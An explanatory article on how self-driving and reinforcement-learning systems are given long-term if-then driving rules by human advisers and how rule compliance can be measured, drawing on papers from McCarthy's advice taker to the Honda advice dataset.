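# Long-term driving rules from human supervisors: how self-driving systems are taught them and how compliance is checked

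## What condition-action advice is and how compliance with it can be measured

Condition-action advice is an instruction of the form "when you see this, do that". For example, a driving instructor tells a learner once to slow down on wet roads and expects the learner to do so on every later drive, most of them without the instructor. Researchers would like to advise self-driving cars in the same way. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (Kim, Misu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this aim with the advice "if you see a child's toy on the sidewalk, slow down". The toy matters because a child may run after it, but a car that only avoids obstacles would pass it at full speed because it is not in the car's way.

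These researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Honda Research Institute, distinguished long-term advice, which might come from a driving instructor, from the short-term advice a passenger gives during the ride. Their experiments dealt with short-term advice, and they left "rule-based global advice" to later work. A year later, Kim, Moon and colleagues studied long-term advice, such as "if the road is wet, slow down," in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*.

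A long-term rule is a condition-action rule that someone gives once and intends to apply whenever the condition is met from then on. It is easy to confuse with other ways of influencing a car.

| Kind | Example | Who gives it, and when | How long it holds | Who notices that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term rule | "If the road is wet, slow down" | An instructor, before the drives it covers | Every later drive | The car |
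| Short-term advice | "Slow down"; "there is a pedestrian crossing" | A passenger, during the drive | The present situation | The passenger |
| Navigation command | "Turn left at the next intersection" | A passenger or route planner, ahead of the junction | Until the car has turned | The passenger or planner chooses the junction; the car finds it |
| Demonstration | A recording of someone slowing on a wet road | A human driver, before training | Nobody has stated it | The driver did; the training process has to infer it |
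| Traffic law | Stop at the white line if the light is red | A public authority, in advance | Until the law changes | The car |

An instruction's wording alone does not determine which row it belongs to. "Drive slow in a school zone" reads like a long-term rule, yet the 2019 paper uses it as an example of the short-term advice that accompanies a single clip. Passengers also use conditions that expire, as in "stay in this lane until we pass the construction". How long an instruction stays in force is a better guide. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions in its driving benchmark partly on this basis, from single manoeuvres through persistent behaviours to programs with conditions.

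Traffic law has the same if-then form as an instructor's rule, though its conditions can include the driver's plans. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) discusses a UK rule that applies when a driver intends to approach a traffic light and the light is red. To apply this rule, a program needs both the colour of the light and the car's planned route.

A recorded demonstration shows what the driver did but not why, so it doesn't directly provide a rule. The driving may also be unlawful, and a car that copies it faithfully will copy violations such as tailgating. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with formal versions of two rules and found frequent violations of both, with more and larger ones for safe following distance than for the speed limit.

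### How a driving model receives instructions

A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and the vehicle's state, such as its speed, into driving actions. Developers fit it to data instead of writing the mapping by hand. In imitation learning, the data are recordings of human or expert drivers, and developers train the controller to reproduce those drivers' actions.

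The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this method. First, the same view of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so developers added a navigation command as an input, an approach known as conditional imitation learning. Second, once the car strays a little from what the expert would have done, it enters situations that the recordings rarely contain, and its errors compound. Adding the navigation command did not fix this. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third problem, causal confusion, in which a controller ties an action to the wrong cue. For example, a controller might learn to slow down when the wipers move, and then speed along a soaked road after the rain has stopped.

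Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take text as well as images and output driving actions or a planned path. In the standard design that Hu and colleagues describe, a large vision-language model combines the inputs into an internal representation, and an "action head" converts that into steering and braking signals, points along a path, or words. Their survey lists human instructions and traffic rules as separate types of text input. Anyone can therefore give a VLA a long-term rule by typing it, but the rule may not change how the VLA drives.

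### Why a long-term rule is harder to follow than a command

When a passenger says "slow down" on a wet road, the passenger has already seen that the road is wet, remembered that wet roads are slippery and decided what to do. The car only has to carry out the decision. With a long-term rule, the car must do all of this itself. People accept this difficulty because one rule can replace many separate instructions. In a simulated self-driving task, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an adviser who gave rules interacted 2 times on average, compared with 232 times for one who advised state by state.

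The car first has to detect the condition. Some conditions involve objects, such as a toy on the pavement, which is small and may be half hidden by a parked car. Others are relations that no camera shows directly, such as who has legal priority over whom. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a compliance monitor that checked 20 autonomous systems at a national competition in China, on real roads with virtual traffic superimposed. The violations suggested that many systems represent other road users as physical boxes, with no record of legal priority. A rule about giving way is of little use to such a system, even if it brakes well.

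Next the car has to recall the rule when it applies and ignore it at other times. *doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far current models are from this. The researchers collected 5,154 instructions that people wrote while watching recorded drives and imagining themselves as taxi passengers, and tested four language-conditioned driving models on most of them. Where they could match an instruction to a later manoeuvre in the recording, the manoeuvre began a median of 24.6 seconds after the moment of the test. Only 9.8% began within the 5 seconds that all the models could plan ahead. The median depends partly on how the researchers cut the recordings, and it does not measure the delay after a passenger speaks. The gap is far longer for a rule that an instructor gave last month.

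Even for turns that began within the 5 seconds, the instruction made little difference to the model Alpamayo 2.0, which moved toward the requested side in 49.3% of its predictions with the instruction and 48.0% without it. That comparison covers fewer than thirty turns, so it cannot rule out a modest effect. Another model, AutoVLA, did respond to the named direction, but part of its response came far too early to be about the turn itself. When the turn was more than a minute away, the response was still about a quarter as strong as in the last 5 seconds. Roy and colleagues point out that some early movement can be sensible preparation. They propose treating each part of an instruction as pending, active, completed or invalidated, and updating that status during the drive. A long-term rule needs a slightly different cycle because it is never completed. A rule for wet roads, for example, returns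 to pending after each wet road.

The advice "slow down" also leaves the choice of action open because it doesn't specify a speed. A sensible driver would pick a different speed for a damp motorway than for a flooded lane.

Finally, rules can conflict. Slowing for the toy may mean braking in front of a lorry that is following too closely. One solution is to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. In *μDrive* (2024), a system for user-written driving rules, a driver's direct request overrides any active rule that conflicts with it. Another solution is to rank the rules. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) built a controller that puts safety first, then regulations, comfort and efficiency, and attaches a far heavier penalty to breaking a rule in a higher tier. They acknowledge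 that these penalties strongly favour higher-tier rules but don't guarantee their priority, because a large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a small breach of a safety rule. The controller records how far it departed from each rule at every step, so an engineer can later see which rules it broke.

### Measuring compliance

Tests of self-driving systems are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model predicts what to do in a recorded drive, but its predictions don't change the recording. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these tests require few resources and are repeatable, but don't show how errors accumulate or whether the model can recover from them. In a closed-loop test, the system drives and its actions affect what happens next, usually in a simulator such as the open-source CARLA.

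A common open-loop score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path at matching moments. It is a poor guide to how well a system drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared ADE with closed-loop driving scores for seven systems and found no significant rank correlation (−0.36, p = 0.43). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. With so few systems, only a strong correlation would have been significant. Still, an open-loop score built from checks on collisions, road boundaries and progress reached a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, so the problem seems to be the displacement measure more than the use of recordings.

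Average displacement error (ADE) is a flawed measure of compliance with long-term rules because it scores a car on how closely it matches the path one driver took on one day. If that driver did not slow down on a wet road, a car that follows an instruction to do so ends up farther from the recorded path and gets a worse score.

A direct test of compliance starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that a program can evaluate, such as "the road is wet" or "the car slowed down." For the second, the tester has to decide slower than what, by how much and within how many seconds. A rule is active whenever its condition is true. The compliance rate is the share of active occasions on which the vehicle did what the rule prescribes. The false activation rate is the share of inactive occasions on which the vehicle took the action anyway.

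A hypothetical test of the wet-road rule uses 1,000 short driving clips, 40 on wet roads and 960 on dry roads. The car slows in 30 of the wet clips and 96 of the dry ones.

- Compliance rate: 30 / 40 = 75%
- False activation rate: 96 / 960 = 10%

If the tester counts every dry clip as a pass, because nobody can break a wet-road rule on a dry road, the score becomes (30 + 960) / 1,000, or 99%. A car that never slows for anything would get 96% on the same scale. A single score is still misleading if the tester marks dry slowdowns as errors. The tested car would then be right in 894 of 1,000 clips, or 89.4%, and would rank below the one that never slows.

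Researchers do use scores of this type. Hajieghrary and colleagues compute compliance with each rule as

$$c = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\alpha_k\,\varphi_k\right)$$

where T is the number of time steps in the drive, α is 1 at steps where the rule applies and 0 elsewhere, and φ is 1 where the vehicle violates it. The sum counts real violations only, but the division is by all steps. Put in the wet-road numbers, with clips for steps, and the result is 99. Hajieghrary and colleagues say openly that a rarely applicable rule scores high "almost automatically", and they use the score only to compare two controllers in the same scenes, where each rule applies about equally often to both. That is a fair use. It does shrink the differences, though: a car that slowed on all 40 wet roads would beat the one in the example by a single point.

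Dividing by active occasions removes this problem but requires defining an occasion. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a study of UK Highway Code rules, averages its compliance score over the video frames in which a rule is active. The competition monitor in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* instead reports the percentage of vehicles that committed each violation. A car that waits correctly at one red light for a minute and then takes two seconds to run the next complies in about 97% of the active frames, but at only one of the two lights. The competition's figures would count it as a violator.

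Many drives contain no situation in which the rule would change what the car does, so testers have to create some. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) found in *TrafficSignBench* that randomly placed traffic rarely tests the rule, because the conflicting vehicle never turns up or the speed limit matches the car's usual speed. In their simulated scenes, a convoy sets off just as the car nears the junction where it must yield, and the forbidden road is the shorter route to the destination. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases.

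The score requires the car to arrive because a car that crashes or gets stuck halfway through a manoeuvre has not shown that it would have obeyed. You et al. similarly give no credit to a car that stops before the stretch of road where its instruction applies. But a score that combines obedience and arrival can make a car look more disobedient than it is, so it is useful to report violations and failures to arrive separately. After Smirnova et al. retrained one planner on rule-abiding drives, it violated the sign in 3.4% of episodes, and in 24.7% it obeyed the sign but failed to reach the destination.

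None of these rates shows that the rule caused the behaviour. Cars slow on dry roads for bends, queues and red lights, so the 10% false activation in the example might be ordinary driving, and some of the 30 wet-road slowdowns might have happened anyway. Running the same scenes without the rule would test this. Smirnova and colleagues did something close to this with their retrained planner. When they replayed 580 scenes without the information that identified each sign, compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. For one crosswalk sign it stayed at 100%, because the road markings and pedestrians were sufficient cues. Their test covers only part of the task. The planner is given each sign's identity, so it never has to detect signs, and the scenes mostly target one rule at a time, which leaves conflicts between rules untested.

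## If-then advice to reinforcement learners, from game agents to a simulated car

*Programs with Common Sense*, which John McCarthy presented in 1958, described a program that people could improve just by telling it things. This "advice taker" would store statements in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program uses statements about where things are, and when one can walk or drive, to deduce that he should walk to his car and then drive to the airport.

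Later researchers gave advice to programs that learn by trial and error, where a new statement has to compete with what the program has already learned. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. One common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent moves that estimate towards

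$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes tries another at random. It starts with no idea which actions are good, so it can take a very long time to discover something that a person watching could have told it in a sentence.

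### Translating a rule into network weights

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch the agent and occasionally give it advice, at any point in training, by writing a suggestion in a simple programming language. A neural network computes the agent's Q-values, and a translator adds each suggestion to that network as extra units and connections.

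Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) illustrate the method with a rule for a video game. If an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north, which takes it away from the enemy and around the obstacle.

The translator first needs definitions of terms such as "near" and "west", which somebody has to write for each new task in terms of what the agent can sense. It then adds a unit that should switch on only when both halves of the condition are true. For illustration, let e be 1 when there is an enemy near and to the west, let o be 1 when there is an obstacle near and to the north, and let both be 0 otherwise. With connection weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, the unit's output is

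$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 4e + 4o - 6$$

The e in the first formula is the usual mathematical constant. If both conditions are true, x is 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one is true, x is −2 and the output is 0.12. If neither is true, the output is close to zero. The unit therefore behaves roughly like the word "and", but it is made of ordinary weights that training can adjust.

Next, the translator connects this unit to the network's output for "move east". If that connection has a weight of 1, the rule adds 0.88 to the value of moving east whenever the full condition is true. The second half of the advice needs memory, because the original condition may no longer hold once the agent has moved east. More units record that the agent has just taken the first step and raise the value of moving north on the next step.

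The agent still compares the values of all its actions, so the advice strongly favors an action but doesn't force it. Experience can also change the advice. If moving east in this situation keeps leading to a trap, the rewards fall short of the estimate, and training weakens the connection between the rule's unit and "move east". If the move only fails when a second enemy is waiting to the east, training can instead add an exception that the adviser left out, by strengthening a connection from the input that detects that enemy so that the unit stays off in that case.

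That is useful when the adviser is wrong or has left something out, but the same process can weaken a correct rule that the adviser meant to be followed strictly, if breaking it earns more reward. The adviser might not notice, because the rule now exists only as weights spread across the network.

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward. Advice helped at whatever stage of training they gave it, as they had already reported for an earlier version of the system in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. Giving more advice later in training could bring further gains, and their method did better than a naive way of using the same advice. These comparisons all measure reward, so they show that the advice was useful but not that the agent followed all of it, because an agent can score well while ignoring part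 of the advice.

Other researchers kept parts of this design. Karpov and others at the University of Texas at Austin used the same kind of translation in the video game NERO, but refined the resulting networks with neuroevolution, which varies and selects whole networks over many generations. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2006), Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues in the Wisconsin group instead penalized the agent for departing from the advice, and reduced the penalty as the agent gained experience. They wanted good advice to speed up learning without bad advice slowing it down.

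### Storing rules and relying on them less over time

A rule is hard to read back once it has become part of a network's weights. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Adam Bignold and colleagues, keeps advice in a separate decision tree that people can read. The agent consults the tree when choosing an action and also learns its own Q-values.

The tree grows when the adviser disagrees with the agent. At each step, the adviser can see the agent's state and the action it intends to take. If the adviser would choose a different action, the agent also shows the earlier situation that led to its current advice, if there is one. The adviser then recommends an action and picks a difference between the two situations as the condition for it. With this method, known as ripple-down rules, the adviser doesn't need to understand the whole tree.

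The researchers' driving task needs only two rules. Suppose a car with an empty tree has an obstacle on its right, and the adviser adds the rule "if there is an obstacle on the right, turn left". Later the car has an obstacle only on its left. The first rule doesn't apply, so the adviser's second rule, "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", goes on the branch for cases where the first rule's condition is false. From then on the car checks its right side first, and checks its left only if the right is clear. If there are obstacles on both sides, the advice is to turn left, because the right side is checked first. If that is a mistake, the adviser can attach an exception to the first rule without changing the second.

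The agent always follows a recommendation when the adviser gives it. When a stored recommendation applies later, the agent follows it with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% with each episode (one attempt at the task). If this means five percentage points, the agent stops using the stored advice after 16 episodes. The researchers hope that by then it has learned the useful parts of the advice from its own rewards.

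Letting the advice fade helped in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to get out. Bignold and colleagues gave the agent a simulated adviser whose recommendations were right 94.9% of the time, a figure from an earlier trial with people. An agent that always followed its stored advice did well at first. But the adviser never returned to a state it had already covered, so wrong recommendations were never corrected, and eventually there were enough of them to stop the car from building momentum. An agent that relied on the advice less over time did better than both the always-obedient agent and an agent with no adviser.

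Fading out the advice did not make up for very low accuracy. When the recommendations were right only 47.4% of the time, an agent that stored them did worse than one that forgot each recommendation after using it, because storing them made it repeat the mistakes far more often. Agents also did worse than an unadvised agent when their advisers covered only a few states at the bottom of the valley, whether the advisers gave rules or advised state by state. The researchers suspect that these agents kept following the advice after it had stopped being useful.

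The driving task was a small simulation on a fixed map, far simpler than CARLA. The car had eight sensors, each of which detected only whether it was touching an obstacle. The agent received these readings and the car's speed, which ranged from 1 to 5 metres per second, but not its position on the map. At each step it could speed up, slow down, turn 5 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The reward was the car's current speed, with a penalty of 100 for each collision. The car could not turn safely at high speed in the narrow corridors.

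Agents with an adviser drove for more steps and collected more reward than the one without. No agent reached the limit of 3,000 steps on average, because some random starting positions made a crash unavoidable. The agent that received rules and the one that received advice for single states performed similarly, but they differed in how often the adviser had to step in.

| Task and extent of the advice | Interactions, advice for single states | Interactions, rules |
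|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, every state | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain car, bottom of valley | 45 | 3 |
| Driving, obstacles to the side | 232 | 2 |

Both columns are for agents that store advice. In mountain car, with the 94.9%-accurate adviser, storing advice instead of forgetting it cut the average number of interactions needed from 134,590 to 255.

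All of the advisers were computer programs. The one that gave driving rules had both rules written in advance and supplied them when they applied, so the count of "2 interactions" excludes the work of coming up with them. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write a rule, but they expect it to take more time and thought than recommending a single action. Still, a person would have to spend more than a hundred times as long on each rule as on each recommended action before rules lost their advantage in the driving task.

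Fading is a bigger problem for long-term rules. The car keeps following these two rules after the advice fades because the reward penalizes collisions. But this task also rewards speed, so the car would keep following a rule like "If the road is wet, slow down" only if driving fast on wet roads caused enough crashes. A supervisor who wants the rule to hold anyway needs to keep the advice in force or change the reward, as later researchers did with rules from the UK Highway Code.

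### What happens to a coach's reasons

People who coach a car often give the general reason for a command. In *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2022), Wang, Zhang and Yang asked six people to talk like driving instructors while watching videos of simulated cars. Some remarks were close to rules, such as "There's a stop sign so we have to stop".

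These researchers used the recordings to build a system that sorts each remark a coach makes during training into a category. "Slow down" reduces the throttle by 0.15, "stop" applies the brake fully, and praise or criticism changes the reward. A coach's command overrides the car's own choice for a short time, and the car learns to repeat the action if it leads to higher reward. Reasoning has its own category, but the system does not act on it. The remark about the stop sign appears both there and under "stop", where its only effect is to apply the brake. The car may still learn on its own to associate stop signs with braking.

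Coaching improved the car's driving in CARLA. On empty roads, the coached car stayed in its lane in all 100 test runs, compared with 60 for the same learning method without a coach. With other vehicles and pedestrians present, it avoided crashing in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 57 without a coach. The researchers list red lights and stop signs among their tasks, but they report results only for lane following, full laps and avoiding collisions, so the results don't show whether the car learned to stop at the signs its coaches had talked about.

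### Training with advice, then acting without it

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) separated learning what advice means from using it to learn a task. In the first stage, which they call grounding, the agent practises simple tasks while a coach gives advice, and it earns reward both for following the advice and for making progress. The resulting policy chooses actions based on the state, the task and the advice.

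The coach then guides this policy through a harder task. The system records what the agent does and trains a second policy to do the same without seeing the advice:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \tau)\right]$$

Here s is the state at time t, τ is the task, a is the action that the coached agent took, and θ denotes the weights of the new policy π. Training raises the probability that π gives to the coached actions. This policy does not receive the advice as input, so it must learn to choose those actions from the state and the task alone. The researchers call this step distillation, and they test the result by measuring how often the agent succeeds at the task without advice.

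The experiments used three simulated settings: a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls; a maze with a simple moving point; and a maze with a four-legged robot called an ant. The advice could be the next action to take, a compass direction, a point to head for, or a phrase such as "Open the blue door".

Advice can contain everything an agent needs and still be in a form that the agent fails to learn to use. The ant barely improved when the coach gave it waypoints as coordinates in the maze. It learned far more easily when the coach gave the same waypoints relative to its current position, although it knew its position and could have converted the coordinates by subtraction.

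Watkins and colleagues got round this by using a form of advice the agent had already learned. A coach guided the agent with relative waypoints, and the system then trained a new policy to produce the same actions from the harder form of advice. This was much faster than starting again by trial and error, but the ability to follow advice did not always carry over to new tasks. In the grid of rooms, about half of the policies that took more abstract advice did poorly on the test tasks and needed extra training on them. In the largest ant maze, the agent usually failed even with advice.

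A failure that is harder to spot is when an agent appears to follow advice but ignores it. If a coach says "open the door" only when there is a door in front of the agent, the agent can learn to open any door it sees, whatever the coach says. The failure would show only when someone said "leave the door closed". Similarly, a driving model trained with the instruction "slow down" only at red lights could pass a test by responding to the light and ignoring the instruction.

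When grounding worked, it saved a lot of supervision. In the point maze, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards, including the supervision used for grounding. These figures count a waypoint, a reward and a single demonstrated action as the same amount of supervision, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Grounding also reduced total supervision in the point maze only when the grounded policy was reused for about four or more new tasks. Coaching did not always produce the best final policy. In two of the ant mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually reached near-perfect success, while the distilled policy stopped improving earlier.

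Most of the coaches were programs that never made mistakes. When the researchers replaced some of the waypoints in the point maze with wrong ones from neighbouring squares, a high error rate hurt the final policy considerably. A real coach might notice the agent going the wrong way and correct it. The researchers also had colleagues coach agents for 30 minutes in small trials. The results were promising, but there were only two or three runs per condition.

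The distilled policy is attractive for driving because an instructor can't sit in every car. Kim, Moon and colleagues had already trained a driving network to internalise advice in 2020. But the coach in this experiment gives only short-term advice, so the final policy has to infer any general rule, much as it would from recorded demonstrations. The policy also contains no stored rule that someone could inspect or withdraw.

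Later driving models have mostly dropped the special programming languages of the 1990s and accept ordinary English. Matching English to a learner's internal representations is still a separate problem. Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025) asked versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to translate instructions into the categories an agent had formed while learning to move an ant through mazes, and the models showed some ability to do so. Maclin and Shavlik could define "near" and "west" in advance, but an agent that forms its own categories may have none that matches the adviser's words.

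## The Honda advice dataset: short-term advice given to a driving network

In their 2019 work on human-to-vehicle advice, Kim and colleagues gave advice in ordinary English to a neural network that predicts speed and steering from video. They wanted to correct a weakness of imitation learning. A network that learns only from recordings attends to whatever best predicts the driver's next action, such as traffic lights and intersections. The researchers found that such networks pay too little attention to pedestrians, who are less useful for prediction, perhaps because drivers pass so many of them without braking. A sentence like "there is a pedestrian crossing" might direct the network to something the recordings had not taught it to notice.

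### How descriptions of driving became advice

The researchers needed driving videos paired with advice, but nobody had advised the drivers on the road. They took 5,675 clips, each about 20 seconds long, from a collection that Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding*. The collection holds 104 hours of driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, with camera video and the car's record of speed and steering.

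Annotators then watched each clip and described it "from a point of view of a driving instructor". They wrote what the driver was doing in one box and what the driver should pay attention to in another. The resulting Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) has 25,549 action descriptions and 20,080 attention descriptions, so a typical clip has several of each.

The researchers reworded these descriptions as advice. "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection". For attention descriptions, they changed only the tense, so "there was a pedestrian" became "there is a pedestrian". A second annotator corrected spelling and grammar.

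The reworded action descriptions are goal-oriented advice, which specifies what the network should do. The attention descriptions are stimulus-driven advice, which identifies something in the scene and lets the network determine the response. Ramanishka and colleagues had used the same two terms to classify actions, and they counted a stop for traffic as stimulus-driven. In HAD, "stop at the red light" is goal-oriented because it specifies an action.

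HAD mostly records the condition and the action of a driving rule in separate sentences. One annotator might write that a pedestrian is crossing and another that the driver should stop, but neither has to write that the car should stop because of the pedestrian, or that it should stop the next time a pedestrian crosses.

### How a sentence changes the predicted speed and steering

The network works on small images, 90 by 160 pixels. An image encoder divides each image into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes every region with 64 numbers, known as features. A second component reads the advice word by word and turns the whole sentence into a single list of 64 numbers, u. The network combines the two by multiplying them number by number:

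$$z_i = x_i \odot u$$

Here x is the list of features for region i, and ⊙ stands for this kind of multiplication.

Suppose there are only two features, one responding to people and the other to lane markings. A region with a pedestrian has the features (0.9, 0.2), and a region of empty road has (0.1, 0.8). If training has turned "there is a pedestrian crossing" into u = (2, 0.5), multiplying each feature by the matching number in u gives (1.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The pedestrian now stands out far more than the lane markings. Real features rarely have such clear meanings, since training determines what each one responds to.

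The controller then gives each region an attention weight, α, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each region's features by its weight, so the regions with high weights have the most influence on the predicted speed and steering. Advice can therefore change the driving by changing these weights.

That suits a remark about a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues argued that it might not be enough for an instruction like "go straight", which doesn't refer to any one part of the image. They therefore multiplied by u again after the attention step:

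$$c_i = \alpha_i \, x_i \odot u$$

The controller predicts speed and steering from these values, so the sentence also affects control directly.

Multiplication can only strengthen or weaken features that the image encoder has already extracted. If no feature responds to a toy on the sidewalk, advice about toys can't strengthen that response. This could happen because a toy may cover only a few pixels in a 90 by 160 pixel image.

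The sentence also has no timing. The network encodes it once and applies the same u to every frame of the clip, while the image features change ten times a second. "Go straight at an intersection then turn left" has the same encoding before the intersection, during the turn and after it. Only the images and the controller's memory of earlier frames can indicate which part applies now.

### Training the network to attend without the advice

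Passengers won't comment on every pedestrian, so the network also has to drive without advice. The researchers trained it on a second copy of the data in which a placeholder meaning "no advice" replaced each sentence of advice. They also added a penalty for attending to different places with and without the advice. They call this internalising advice. They applied it to stimulus-driven advice, reasoning that a driver should notice traffic lights, signs and pedestrians whether or not anyone mentions them.

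The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^{w}_{t,i} \, \log \frac{\alpha^{w}_{t,i}}{\alpha^{wo}_{t,i}}$$

The superscripts w and wo mean with and without advice, t is the moment in the clip, i is the image region, and λ is the penalty's weight in training. The researchers tried several values of λ and chose 50.

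Take an image with just three regions: a pedestrian, a parked car and the sky. With the advice, the network's attention weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Without it, they are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.66 - 0.09 - 0.14 = 0.43$$

If training moves the weights without advice to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), the divergence falls to about 0.02. If the network instead gives the pedestrian almost no weight without advice, as in (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), the divergence rises to about 1.73. The divergence is largest when the network gives little weight to a region that it weighted heavily with advice.

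The formula doesn't specify which set of weights has to change, so training could also close the gap by making the network respond less to the advice. When attending to the pedestrian helps predict what the driver did, the rest of the training objective discourages this because it would reduce accuracy. The penalty also applies only to where the network attends, so a network could attend to the pedestrian in both cases and still not brake.

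The idea came from *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), which used the same kind of penalty to make a network that writes explanations attend to the same regions as the network that drives. Later papers replaced the advice with other guides to where a network should attend. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) penalised a driving network when its attention departed from masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. The network needed the masks only in training, and it drove better in the CARLA simulator, especially when it had little training data. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies a similar penalty to robots, using recordings of where people looked.

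Context distillation for language models is similar to the method Watkins and colleagues used for their agents. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a student model learns to answer without an instruction the way a teacher model answers with it. This method matches outputs, whereas the 2019 penalty matches attention. A driving network would similarly be trained to choose the same speed with and without the advice, which is closer to what a supervisor wants from a rule.

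### Prediction errors with and without advice

Kim and colleagues tested the network open-loop, comparing its predicted speed and steering-wheel angle with the human driver's. The baseline was a similar network with attention but no advice. The errors shown are medians.

| Advice in training | Advice in the test | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 3.98 | 3.92 |
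| Goal-oriented | Goal-oriented | 4.25 | 3.53 |
| Stimulus-driven | Stimulus-driven | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| Both kinds | Goal-oriented | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Both kinds | Stimulus-driven | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Stimulus-driven | Withheld | 3.55 | 4.01 |
| Stimulus-driven, with the internalising penalty | Withheld | 3.36 | 3.96 |

Stimulus-driven advice cut the speed error by about 18%, and goal-oriented advice cut the steering error by about 10%. But the network given only goal-oriented advice had a speed error of 4.25 km/h, about 7% worse than the baseline, and its predicted speeds also correlated less well with the human's. This contradicts the researchers' statement that all their advised models scored better than the models without advice.

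Steering improved because advice such as "turn left" can indicate which way the driver will go at an intersection, while the baseline has to predict this without advice. A navigation command would supply the same information, so the fairest comparison would have been with a baseline that was given the route. The researchers don't report one.

The network trained on both kinds of advice had a speed error of 3.78 km/h whichever kind it received in the test. Perhaps the two kinds were equally helpful, or perhaps its speed predictions didn't depend much on the advice. Replacing its image encoder with a deeper one, Inception v3, reduced the error to 2.89 km/h, a bigger difference than any of the advice made.

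Two example frames chosen by the researchers show why these errors don't reliably indicate whether the network took the advice. In one, the advice was "There is a person with a stroller crossing the crosswalk", and the human driver had stopped. The baseline predicted 10.4 km/h and the advised network 6.7 km/h, an improvement that would still have moved the car towards the stroller. In the other, the advice was to be cautious after a turn because of pedestrian crosswalks. The human drove at 25.3 km/h, the baseline predicted 24.8 and the advised network 22.0. Slowing down was a reasonable response to the advice, but it raised the speed error from 0.5 to 3.3 km/h because the human hadn't slowed as much.

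Researchers already had reason to doubt that open-loop errors of this kind show how well a network drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained many networks and compared their prediction errors with how well they drove in CARLA. The two were only weakly related, and networks with identical errors could drive very differently. The relation was especially weak when the errors were measured on recordings of expert driving from a single forward-facing camera, a set-up close to HAD's.

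Current systems still show this gap, even with better open-loop scores. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on turns. On recorded frames, the four models that were scored planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. When six models had to drive the turns themselves in realistic simulators, they completed 36% on average, under a more lenient standard.

### Advice written after the driver has acted

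A more basic problem with HAD is that the annotators watched the whole clip before writing their advice, so they knew what the driver had done. The network receives that advice from the first frame. "Go straight and stop at an intersection" therefore describes, several seconds in advance, the behaviour that the network has to predict. Using the sentence as a forecast will lower the network's error even if the advice has taught it nothing about driving.

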